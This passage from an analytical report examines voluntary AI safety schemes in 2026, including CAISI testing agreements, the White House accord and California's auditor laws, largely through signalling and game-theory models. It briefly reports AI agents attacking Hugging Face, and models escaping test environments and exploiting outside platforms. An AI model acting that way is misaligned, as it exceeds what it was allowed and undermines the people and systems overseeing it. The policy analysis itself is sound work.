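The government may therefore learn a great deal about a developer that takes part. Customers and investors learn much less, because NIST's announcement names the developers but gives no test results, and a developer can agree to a test without passing it. The developers' stated reasons don't help either, because a company with a dangerous model could give the same ones. For example, Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that Microsoft's head of responsible AI said rigorous testing is essential to building trust.

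### Meta as the last developer outside

At the start of May 2026, four of the six large American developers had no agreement with CAISI. If one of the six was high-risk, the average chance that a developer without an agreement was the high-risk one was at most 25%. A few days later only Meta had no agreement, so the maximum rose to 100%, although Meta had done nothing new. The actual chance could be much lower, and would still be only one in six if the order of joining had nothing to do with risk.

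Meta had not yet signed an agreement with CAISI in June, when the New York Times reported that officials had been pressing the company by email to submit its models. Meta's spokesman replied that it was working through the details and hoped to sign soon, according to Engadget's *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*. It is unclear whether Meta later signed.

The delay has several innocent explanations. Stanciuc points out that Meta has spent heavily on designs it wants to keep secret, that an earlier breach had put its training secrets at risk, and that few details were available about what the reviewers would do. Meta had also only recently changed how it releases models. Anyone could download its Llama models, so the government could test those without an agreement, though only after release, but Muse Spark, released in April, was closed.

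Meta refused to sign the EU code, but here it said it would sign soon, which is different from refusing. Announcing an intention is easy, so Meta's reply is weak evidence of safety, but a delay of a few weeks is also weak evidence of danger.

### The order on pre-release review

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that told officials to design a broader review scheme (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). A developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides this using classified tests of hacking ability. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

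The order does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval. *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (BBB National Programs, 2026) examines what happens when government oversight depends so heavily on companies volunteering. One danger is that the developers with the least confidence in their models will decline. BBB National Programs recommends industry self-regulation as the alternative, and it runs such schemes itself.

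Suppose a developer that takes part gains goodwill worth 3 and loses 1 in staff time and delay. If the review goes badly, the government restricts the model and the developer loses 20. A safe developer has a 2% chance of a bad review and a risky one has a 30% chance. The safe developer expects to gain 1.6 and joins, while the risky one expects to lose 4 and stays out. This weakens oversight because the government never sees the models that most need a review, but it lets outsiders infer risk more easily from a developer's absence, since only risky developers stay out.

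Outsiders can't easily infer high risk from a developer's absence because they don't know who could have joined. The administration presented its finished framework to developers, including Meta, on 4 August and did not plan to publish it. A person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined which models count as state of the art or as a national security risk (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). The framework also appears to leave out models that anyone can download, and companies that make them were unsure whether they could submit one. If customers came to prefer "government-approved" models, these companies could lose sales for lacking an approval they had no way to get.

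Taking part may also be harder for some companies than others for reasons unrelated to safety. Nolan reports that a company's staff might have only limited access to a model during the review. This would set back a developer more if it uses its newest model for its own research. But TechTarget warns that companies with federal contracts may in practice have to take part. They would then join whether their models were safe or risky.

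### The action against Anthropic's models

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government used its export-control powers to require Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic found this so hard to enforce that it switched the models off for everyone.

Anthropic had been one of the first two developers to agree to CAISI's tests, and Herald Business reports that it had submitted its latest models. Taking part did not protect the company from one of the harshest measures the government had taken against an AI developer's products. BBB National Programs notes that the order contains no safe harbor (a rule that shields companies that cooperate).

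We can't tell from this case whether cooperation made things worse for Anthropic. The government cited national security, but the reports don't establish whether CAISI's tests prompted the action. Anthropic was also in a separate dispute with the administration. Earlier in the year it had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026). Meta, which had no agreement, received only emails, but Engadget describes its Muse Spark model as less powerful than other companies' frontier models. The different treatment could reflect the models' capabilities, politics or both.

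The action could make other developers more or less willing to accept a voluntary review. A developer might conclude that a review gives the government information it can use against the company. Or it might conclude, as Stanciuc suggests, that a voluntary review is the gentler option when the government is willing to act against a released product.

In the earlier example, suppose the government would restrict a risky model with 25% probability even if its developer stayed out of the review. Joining then raises the chance of restriction by only five percentage points, which lowers the developer's expected payoff by 1. Its expected net gain from joining is 1, so it joins, and so does the safe developer. When a government can restrict models whether or not their developers join, more developers of risky models may volunteer, and volunteering reveals less about a model's risk.

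### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, including the risk that they unintentionally break into other systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and then an independent outside auditor or evaluator should do the same. An independent committee of the board should oversee the monitoring and both checks.

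The accord is one page long and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that it set no penalties or timetable. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the companies agreed to it, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support.

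Signing a document like the White House accord is weak evidence that a company is safe, because safe and risky companies are both willing to sign. Signing would be stronger evidence if the outside auditor had to publish its findings, since a risky company would then have more to lose. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the accord also sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be.

On 3 December, officials met all six signatories, with SpaceX representing xAI. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they were to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they would "aim" to have the board committee review their compliance.

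These dates make the accord more informative than it was in September. A company that had no auditor on 1 January would have broken a specific promise that all its peers had made, and that would be a stronger warning than a missing signature. But the companies hire their own auditors, so the auditors have the same reason to be lenient that TRUSTe had.

### Microsoft and Amazon

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the lunch, but neither company signed. If absence were a reliable sign of risk, we would expect the same companies to be missing from every scheme. The table compares the six large American developers in the CAISI reports.

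| Developer | CAISI agreement | White House accord | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2024 | Signed | All chapters |
| Anthropic | August 2024 | Signed | All chapters |
| Google | May 2026 | Signed | All chapters |
| xAI | May 2026 | Signed | Safety chapter only |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | Did not sign | All chapters |
| Meta | None by late June 2026 | Signed | None |

An observer would worry about Microsoft if they saw only the accord, but about Meta if they saw only the other two columns. Microsoft's absence from the accord is very weak evidence that it is avoiding scrutiny, because it had already accepted government tests and the whole EU code, both of which require more of it than the accord does. The same is true of Amazon, which has also signed the whole EU code.

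A company might not sign a one-page accord for ordinary reasons. Its lawyers may have wanted more time with a recently circulated draft, or its representative at the lunch may not have had authority to sign. It may also have disliked a text that a competitor wrote. The chipmaker AMD and the software company Palantir also had guests at the lunch and did not sign. They might have thought the accord was meant for companies that train frontier models, although Nvidia, which is best known for its chips, did sign.

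Meta joined the scheme with the lowest requirements and was slow to join or refused the others. A company with weak safety practices would behave this way, but so would one that prefers American self-regulation to government tests and European rules. Meta also drafted the accord, so it could have set the requirements at a level it already met. Its signature should do little to offset the modest increase in estimated risk that its refusal of the EU code justified.

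### The pledges to admit embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI then matched the pledge. These evaluators could see how a developer trains and uses a model before release, as well as the finished product. The pledge commits a developer to more than the accord does, at least if the evaluators may choose what to examine and publish what they find.

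OpenAI's response slightly resembles unraveling, because one developer offered to be more open and a rival followed. But the unraveling argument is about developers disclosing evidence, and a pledge contains none. OpenAI may have imitated Anthropic only to avoid looking less careful, and a risky developer would do the same as long as the promise imposed no burden.

Political pressure is another possible motive. In August, Republican attorneys general from 15 states asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the attack on Hugging Face, and the House cybersecurity committee asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing, the Khaleej Times reports. Such pressure gives a company good reason to offer outside supervision before lawmakers impose it.

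The terms of access would help distinguish these motives. A developer that expects good findings should be willing to let evaluators publish without its permission. One that is imitating a rival would more likely copy the rival's wording and keep control over publication. One acting mainly for political reasons would probably give enough access to satisfy officials, and might reduce it once they lose interest.

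Knowing which developers follow would also help. If unraveling is at work, the next safest developers will make the same offer and audiences will trust the remaining ones less. If developers are imitating each other, the offer will spread among close rivals regardless of their safety, and if they are responding to pressure, it will come from companies that face inquiries. Internal messages released in a lawsuit would be more direct evidence than any of these patterns.

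So far, imitation and pressure explain OpenAI's pledge at least as well as unraveling does, and the pledge should barely change an observer's estimate of risk until evaluators start work. The Standard's report on the December meeting mentions external auditors but not embedded evaluators, so it doesn't establish whether either company has carried out its pledge.

### A model of commitments with penalties

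A game-theoretic model in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) helps explain when promises like these change behavior. In the model, two developers race for a large prize. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which require money and time, or skips them and moves faster. Skipping them risks a disaster in which the developer loses everything it has gained.

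In the main example, a developer that skips precautions moves 1.5 times as fast. If the chance of disaster is 60% and the prize is worth 100 per round at the safe speed, two safe developers get 50 each, ignoring the small earnings and costs along the way. Two unsafe developers would get 75 each because they finish sooner, but the risk of disaster reduces this to an average of 30. If only one is unsafe, it wins the whole prize and gets 60 on average, while the safe one gets nothing. Each developer therefore does better by skipping precautions whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both were safe.

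This conflict arises when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, developers choose safety without help. Below it, the two developers together do better by taking the risk.

Han and colleagues then let the developers promise each other to be safe. The promise binds only if both make it. If one developer breaks it, either the other developer or an outside institution slows it down as punishment. A developer that punishes the other also slows itself down. Developers follow one of five strategies and tend to copy those that do well.

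| Strategy | Promises safety? | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| AS-in | Yes | Safe if the other also promises, otherwise unsafe; never punishes |
| AS-out | No | Always safe |
| AU-in | Yes | Always unsafe, so it breaks its promise |
| AU-out | No | Always unsafe |
| PS | Yes | Like AS-in, but punishes a partner that breaks its promise |

When the chance of disaster is low, most developers end up making no promise and taking risks (AU-out). At medium levels, those that promise and punish (PS) dominate. At high levels, most are safe without promising anything (AS-out), because caution is then in their own interest. Whether the lack of a promise suggests unsafe behavior therefore depends on the chance of disaster.

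Punishing only broken promises also worked better than punishing every unsafe developer. It left developers free to take risks where risk-taking is beneficial in the model, and it reduced unsafe behavior in much of the range where the developers' interests conflict. Punishment by an outside institution had similar results. But when punishing harmed the punisher too, some developers promised safety and broke their word (AU-in). The White House accord has no penalties, so such developers risk little beyond their reputation. Han and colleagues suggest using reputation as a punishment, which requires someone to discover the broken promise and make it public.

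The model assumes that developers can see whether a rival has kept its promise, which is much harder to check with real AI companies. It also has only two developers, whereas the accord has six signatories. Han and colleagues expect the basic race to work similarly with more players, but leave commitments among larger groups to future work.

A more serious limitation is that a disaster in the model harms only the developer that took the risk, so the model counts risk-taking as beneficial even when the chance of disaster is as high as 30%. If disasters also harmed the public, precautions would be worthwhile at much lower levels of risk, and developers free to make no promise could do a great deal of damage at those levels.

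## California's voluntary audits

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813, which Mondaq describes as the country's first regulatory framework for AI auditors. The laws set rules on who may do this work, but neither requires a developer to hire an auditor. Twenty days later, the companies signed the White House accord, under which each hires its own outside auditor.

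### Rules for auditors

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, and from 1 January 2029 only those on it may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California. Such an audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The statute, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars auditors from reviewing their own work or having a financial interest in the client beyond a reasonable fee. They also may not assign anyone who, as an employee of the client in the past 12 months, had a major role in the work being audited.

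SB 813 adds a voluntary rank for auditors above registration. An auditor can ask the state's Government Operations Agency to designate it an independent verification organization (IVO), which means the agency recognizes its expertise in assessing AI risks. An IVO may charge the developer market rates, but its fee can't depend on the result. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers don't have to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to operate in the state.

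A customer who read only the CBS News headline "California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments" might think the state's voluntary audits are compulsory. Such a customer would assume that every developer has had one, and wouldn't check whether a particular developer had.

Early drafts of SB 813, summarized in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had private bodies certify AI models and withdraw the certificates of models that fell short. An analysis by the California Assembly describes another draft with "advanced safety standards" for systems well above the legal minimum. The final law includes neither certification nor advanced standards. Developers receive an audit report instead of a certificate, so customers who see "audited by an IVO" learn who did the checking but not what the auditor checked or found.

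A covered audit may also be easier to pass for a developer that has promised less. SB 53, the state's earlier law on frontier AI, requires large developers to follow safety frameworks they write themselves. Suppose one developer makes 10 promises in its framework and another makes 40, and each has a 98% chance of keeping any one of them. If the promises are independent, the first developer has an 82% chance of keeping them all, and the second has a 45% chance. If only the second declined an audit, an observer could easily conclude, wrongly, that it was the riskier developer.

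### When developers can start refusing

The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, brought two deadlines forward.

| Step | Deadline in the statute | Deadline after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Agency publishes criteria and application rules for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Agency opens the register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
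| Ban on covered audits by unregistered auditors begins | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

The order sets a date of 1 May 2027 for the IVO criteria and 1 December 2027 for the register. Mondaq's summary gives both dates for the register, in different passages.

The first designation has no set date. Auditors need the criteria before they can apply, and the agency must then judge their applications. Until it approves an auditor, developers have no IVO audit to refuse. Safe and risky developers alike will lack one, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and an observer learns nothing about a developer's risk from the missing audit. Developers can already hire other outside auditors, but declining to do so is a separate choice.

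The absence of an IVO audit may remain weak evidence for some time after that, because there may be too few IVOs to meet demand. Under the earlier formula for developers without evidence, if half of all developers can't find an auditor and audits are free for the rest, 71% of developers have nothing to show. An observer who starts with a 10% chance that a developer is high-risk should raise it only to 14% if the developer has no audit.

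### Who would see the results

After a covered audit, the auditor must give the client a report on the audit's scope, results and limitations. The report must state whether the client followed its own safety rules and, where appropriate, suggest remedies for any deficiencies. Neither law requires anyone to publish this report. The register will describe the auditors, including their methods and qualifications, but not their clients or findings. IVOs must send the agency and the legislature an annual report, which covers their standards, governance and funding but need not include audit results.

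The public therefore will not be able to tell whether a developer never sought an audit, abandoned one that was going badly, got a bad report, or got a good report and kept it private.

This secrecy also makes a published good report less convincing. Suppose 20% of developers are high-risk, and that any one auditor has a 90% chance of giving a low-risk developer a good report and a 30% chance of giving a high-risk developer one. If each developer hires one auditor, a developer that publishes a good report has an 8% chance of being high-risk. If each can quietly try up to three auditors and publish the first good report, that chance is 14%, because a high-risk developer's chance of getting a good report rises to 66%, assuming the auditors' mistakes are independent.

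State officials will know little more than the public, because the agency won't routinely receive audit results. It can obtain information about an audit if someone reports an auditor for misconduct. Large customers can ask to read the report in confidence, as they do with SOC 2, but monthly subscribers can't.

Lawyers writing on Mondaq already advise investors to do "targeted follow-up" if a company has unresolved deficiencies or no audit record. This resembles the European Commission's response to companies that didn't sign its code. An investor negotiating a large stake could ask whether the company has ever started an audit, who conducted it and how it ended. A company that had hidden a bad report would then have to disclose it, refuse to answer or lie. People who buy shares on the stock market don't have the opportunity to ask these questions.

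### The incentive from lawsuits

Under SB 813, the fact that an audit took place under a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system. According to Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, but courts may count an audit in the developer's favor. This gives developers some reason to seek one.

That reason may be strongest for risky developers, since they expect more lawsuits. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance of facing a $1 billion claim and a careless one has a 5% chance. If an audit reduces what a defendant pays by a tenth, it is worth $1 million to the careful developer and $5 million to the careless one. But the injured party may obtain the report. If a report full of unrepaired faults increased the payment by a fifth instead, the careless developer would expect to lose $10 million by having the audit. Whether the clause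 attracts safe or risky developers therefore depends on how much weight courts give to an audit's findings.

The clause doesn't address developers that have no audit, and SB 813 creates no liability solely for failing to follow one of its standards. A developer that skips the audit gives up a possible advantage in court but seems to risk no new penalty, so safe developers are free to skip it too.

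The early drafts offered much more. In the first, a certificate would have been a defense to liability for injury or damage. In the next, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured party proved otherwise. A developer would have needed a strong reason to give up that protection, so declining certification would have been more informative, provided that risky developers couldn't get certificates too.

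### A hypothetical developer under the law

The cost and attention formulas show how these features combine. As a rough guide to the cost, METR used about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). OpenAI supplied the credits free. That investigation covered one incident, so a full audit might need more.

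The other figures here are invented. The audit costs $10 million in fees and computing, $20 million in staff time and $30 million in delayed sales. The developer expects the audit to save it $10 million in lawsuits, which leaves a net cost of $50 million. Moving from the lowest possible safety reputation to the highest is worth $1 billion, so c is 0.05. A quarter of the audience, measured by its spending, notices whether a developer has published an audit. As before, safety scores run evenly from 0 to 1, and the least safe tenth of developers are high-risk.

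The threshold is 2 × 0.05 ÷ 0.25 = 0.4, so the 40% of developers with scores below 0.4 abstain. If a developer with a score of 0.3 published an audit, the attentive quarter would raise their estimate of its score from 0.2, the average for silent developers, to 0.3. That increase would be worth $25 million to the developer, half the cost of the audit.

| Assumptions | Net cost c | Share of the audience that notices | Developers without a published audit | Probability that one of them is high-risk |
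|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law as enacted | 0.05 | 25% | 40% | 25% |
| Audit saves $40 million in lawsuits | 0.02 | 25% | 16% | 63% |
| Public list makes abstention visible | 0.05 | 80% | 12.5% | 80% |
| Hardly anyone notices | 0.05 | 8% | 100% | 10% |

The second row represents stronger legal protection, like that in the early drafts, and assumes that safe and risky developers save the same amount. If the saving exceeded the full $60 million cost, every developer would get an audit for its own protection, whether or not it published the report. The audience would then have to interpret a refusal to publish, which is more suspicious than a refusal to be audited because publishing costs much less than an audit.

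In the third row, the developer with a score of 0.3 no longer abstains. More customers are now attentive, and they value a silent developer at about 0.06, so publishing an audit is worth about $190 million. The model leaves out harm to people other than customers. If customers received only half the benefit of greater safety, a quarter of developers would abstain even with the list, and the probability in the last column would fall from 80% to 40%.

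### Making abstention informative

A public list of eligible developers would help the audience notice which ones have no audit, and distinguish developers that declined from companies the scheme doesn't cover. California could base the list on SB 53, which already defines large frontier developers. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these are developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that earn more than $500 million a year with their affiliates. For each developer, the list could show the date, scope and auditor of its latest audit, or that it has none. The list would be fair only if IVOs had the capacity to audit every developer on it.

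Publishing failures would discourage risky developers from applying. Suppose an application costs 1 and a good report is worth 5. If failures are kept secret, a low-risk developer with the 90% chance of a good report used above expects to gain 3.5, and a high-risk one with a 30% chance expects to gain 0.5, so both apply. If failures are published and each costs the developer 4, the low-risk developer still expects to gain 3.1, but the high-risk one expects to lose 2.3, so only the low-risk developer applies. A developer with a 50% chance would expect to lose 0.5 and also stay away, so some abstainers would be cautious companies unsure of the result.

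The rule would have to cover abandoned audits too, or developers would stop audits they were about to fail. An IVO could notify the state when it signs a contract, so the state would know if an audit never produced a result. The state might also give developers time to fix faults before it published anything, because otherwise they would have a reason not to look for them.

The third change would be for the state to assign auditors. SB 813 prevents a developer from paying more for a good result, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. At a California Senate hearing, METR's Rif Saurous described auditors as "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, CalMatters reports. An assigned auditor depends less on pleasing the developer, and the developer can't look for a lenient one, so a good report is more credible. However, some careful developers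 might refuse to show their secrets to an auditor they hadn't chosen. The state could reduce that problem by letting developers object to an auditor if they state a conflict of interest, such as the auditor's work for a close rival.

### How auditors' incentives affect a pass

Even an independent auditor may not check carefully. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market, proposed by Clark and Hadfield (2019), in which AI companies must choose a private regulator. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good detection methods. The companies see that choice and then decide whether to take safety precautions in a race like the one in Han and colleagues' model of voluntary commitments.

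Bova and colleagues compare two ways for a government to pay regulators. A "bounty" rewards a regulator only for catching an unsafe company. Under a "vigilant" incentive, the government pays every regulator but takes the money back if it finds that the regulator missed unsafe behavior.

In the main example, good methods cost a regulator 1 and catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, while poor methods cost nothing and never catch one. The government pays 1.2. The important case is a company that takes precautions only when its regulator uses good methods.

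| Payment scheme | Regulator's profit with good methods | Regulator's profit with poor methods |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a regulator that invests in good methods deters the company from unsafe behavior, so it catches no one and loses its investment. Regulators then learn not to invest, and companies go back to taking risks. Bova and colleagues warn that these regulators give "a false impression of safety". Under the vigilant scheme, a regulator that deters unsafe behavior keeps its payment, while one with poor methods loses it.

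The vigilant scheme doesn't work perfectly. In simulations where regulators and companies copy whoever is doing well, many but not all regulators invest in good methods in the range where the race is a problem. If companies are unsafe whatever the regulator does, a regulator with good methods loses money under both schemes at this level of payment. A larger payment would fix that, but it would also cause more unnecessary caution when the risk of disaster is low.

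These incentives determine how informative a pass is. Suppose 20% of companies are unsafe and every safe company passes. If the regulator catches 60% of unsafe companies, a company that passes has a 9% chance of being unsafe. If the regulator catches none, the chance stays at 20%, and the lack of a pass reveals nothing about safety either, since a company may go without one because it dislikes the fee.

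California's IVOs will earn their money from developers, not from a government reward. But the agency can revoke an IVO's designation if it fails to follow appropriate standards or acts in ways that cast doubt on its competence. The threat of revocation could work like the vigilant incentive if an IVO would lose enough business along with its designation. The agency would also have to find out independently what IVOs had missed, for example by comparing their reports with later incidents, but SB 813 gives it no routine access to those reports.

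Another difference is that companies in the model can't avoid regulators altogether, whereas under SB 813 a risky developer can go without an audit or choose the least demanding IVO. The model is therefore a better guide to a compulsory scheme than to a voluntary one.

### The November recommendations

California may soon move toward stronger rules. Newsom's September order also asked the agency to study them, including audits by IVOs based inside developers' offices. The resulting paper, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. It recommends that the state set baseline standards and that developers undergo independent testing throughout a model's training, development and release. Four outside experts advised the agency, including Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the proposal that Bova and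 colleagues modeled.

The state would license IVOs and could revoke the license of any IVO that lacked independence or technical skill. IVOs would turn the state's standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings. CalMatters reports that the paper also suggests considering whether officials should assign the auditors. Another proposal would let the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model.

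*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) justifies these proposals by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. It also cites the danger of AI systems designing their own successors. Newsom objects to letting companies regulate themselves. A voluntary scheme also lets the riskiest developers stay out.

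The most detailed objection from business predated the paper and concerned the register. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" at a hearing because AI auditing lacks objective standards, according to Citizen Portal's summary. She warned that a register without such standards would lead to questionable audits and breed distrust. Industry associations such as TechCA had also opposed a 2025 draft, according to a California Senate analysis.

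Bennett's objection is more serious for compulsory audits than for a register. If nobody has an accepted way to measure catastrophic risk, a compulsory pass could make an untested claim look official. But this is mainly an argument about when to require audits and what they should cover. The state could start by requiring audits of things auditors already know how to check, such as security controls and whether a developer ran the tests it promised. Bova and colleagues also warn that regulation can slow companies down where the risk is low and speed is valuable. How much that matters for frontier models depends on how dangerous they are, which the audits are meant to measure.

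Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, told CalMatters that the company was encouraged by progress on independent evaluation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority, but the statement CalMatters quotes doesn't mention audits. The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts, and legislators could introduce bills from 7 December.

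The 2025 Senate analysis describes AB 1405 as preparation in case the law later requires audits. MLex (2026) reports that Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, also sees the two laws as a first step and expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". The prospect of compulsory audits gives safe developers another reason to abstain, since they might reasonably wait to see what a compulsory audit would involve before paying for a voluntary one.

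### Replacing silence with a finding

A compulsory audit gives observers direct evidence of a developer's risk. Suppose 20 of 100 developers are high-risk, and the audit fails 60% of high-risk developers and 5% of low-risk ones. Then 12 high-risk and 4 low-risk developers fail. A developer that fails has a 75% chance of being high-risk, and one that passes has about a 10% chance. A developer with no audit is breaking the law, like a Los Angeles restaurant with no hygiene card.

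Customers and investors would benefit directly only if they could see the results. Under the November proposals, the unredacted findings would go to regulators. If regulators kept them secret, outsiders would still have to interpret silence. They could take some comfort from a model being on sale if they knew that regulators blocked models that failed. A published summary that left out trade secrets and security weaknesses would help them more.

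On 10 September, the day after he signed the two auditing laws, Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires independent child safety audits of companies that run companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. A company that runs such a chatbot must have this audit even if it declines every voluntary audit of its models.

Illinois's SB 315 makes audits compulsory from 2028. This could make abstention in California more informative even if California's audits stay voluntary. Under SB 813, the agency must avoid duplicate work where practicable, including by accepting audits that companies prepared for similar requirements. If an Illinois audit qualified, a developer that already had one could meet California's standard at little extra cost. In the example above, if c fell from 0.05 to 0.01, the share of developers abstaining would fall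 from 40% to 8%, all of them high-risk.
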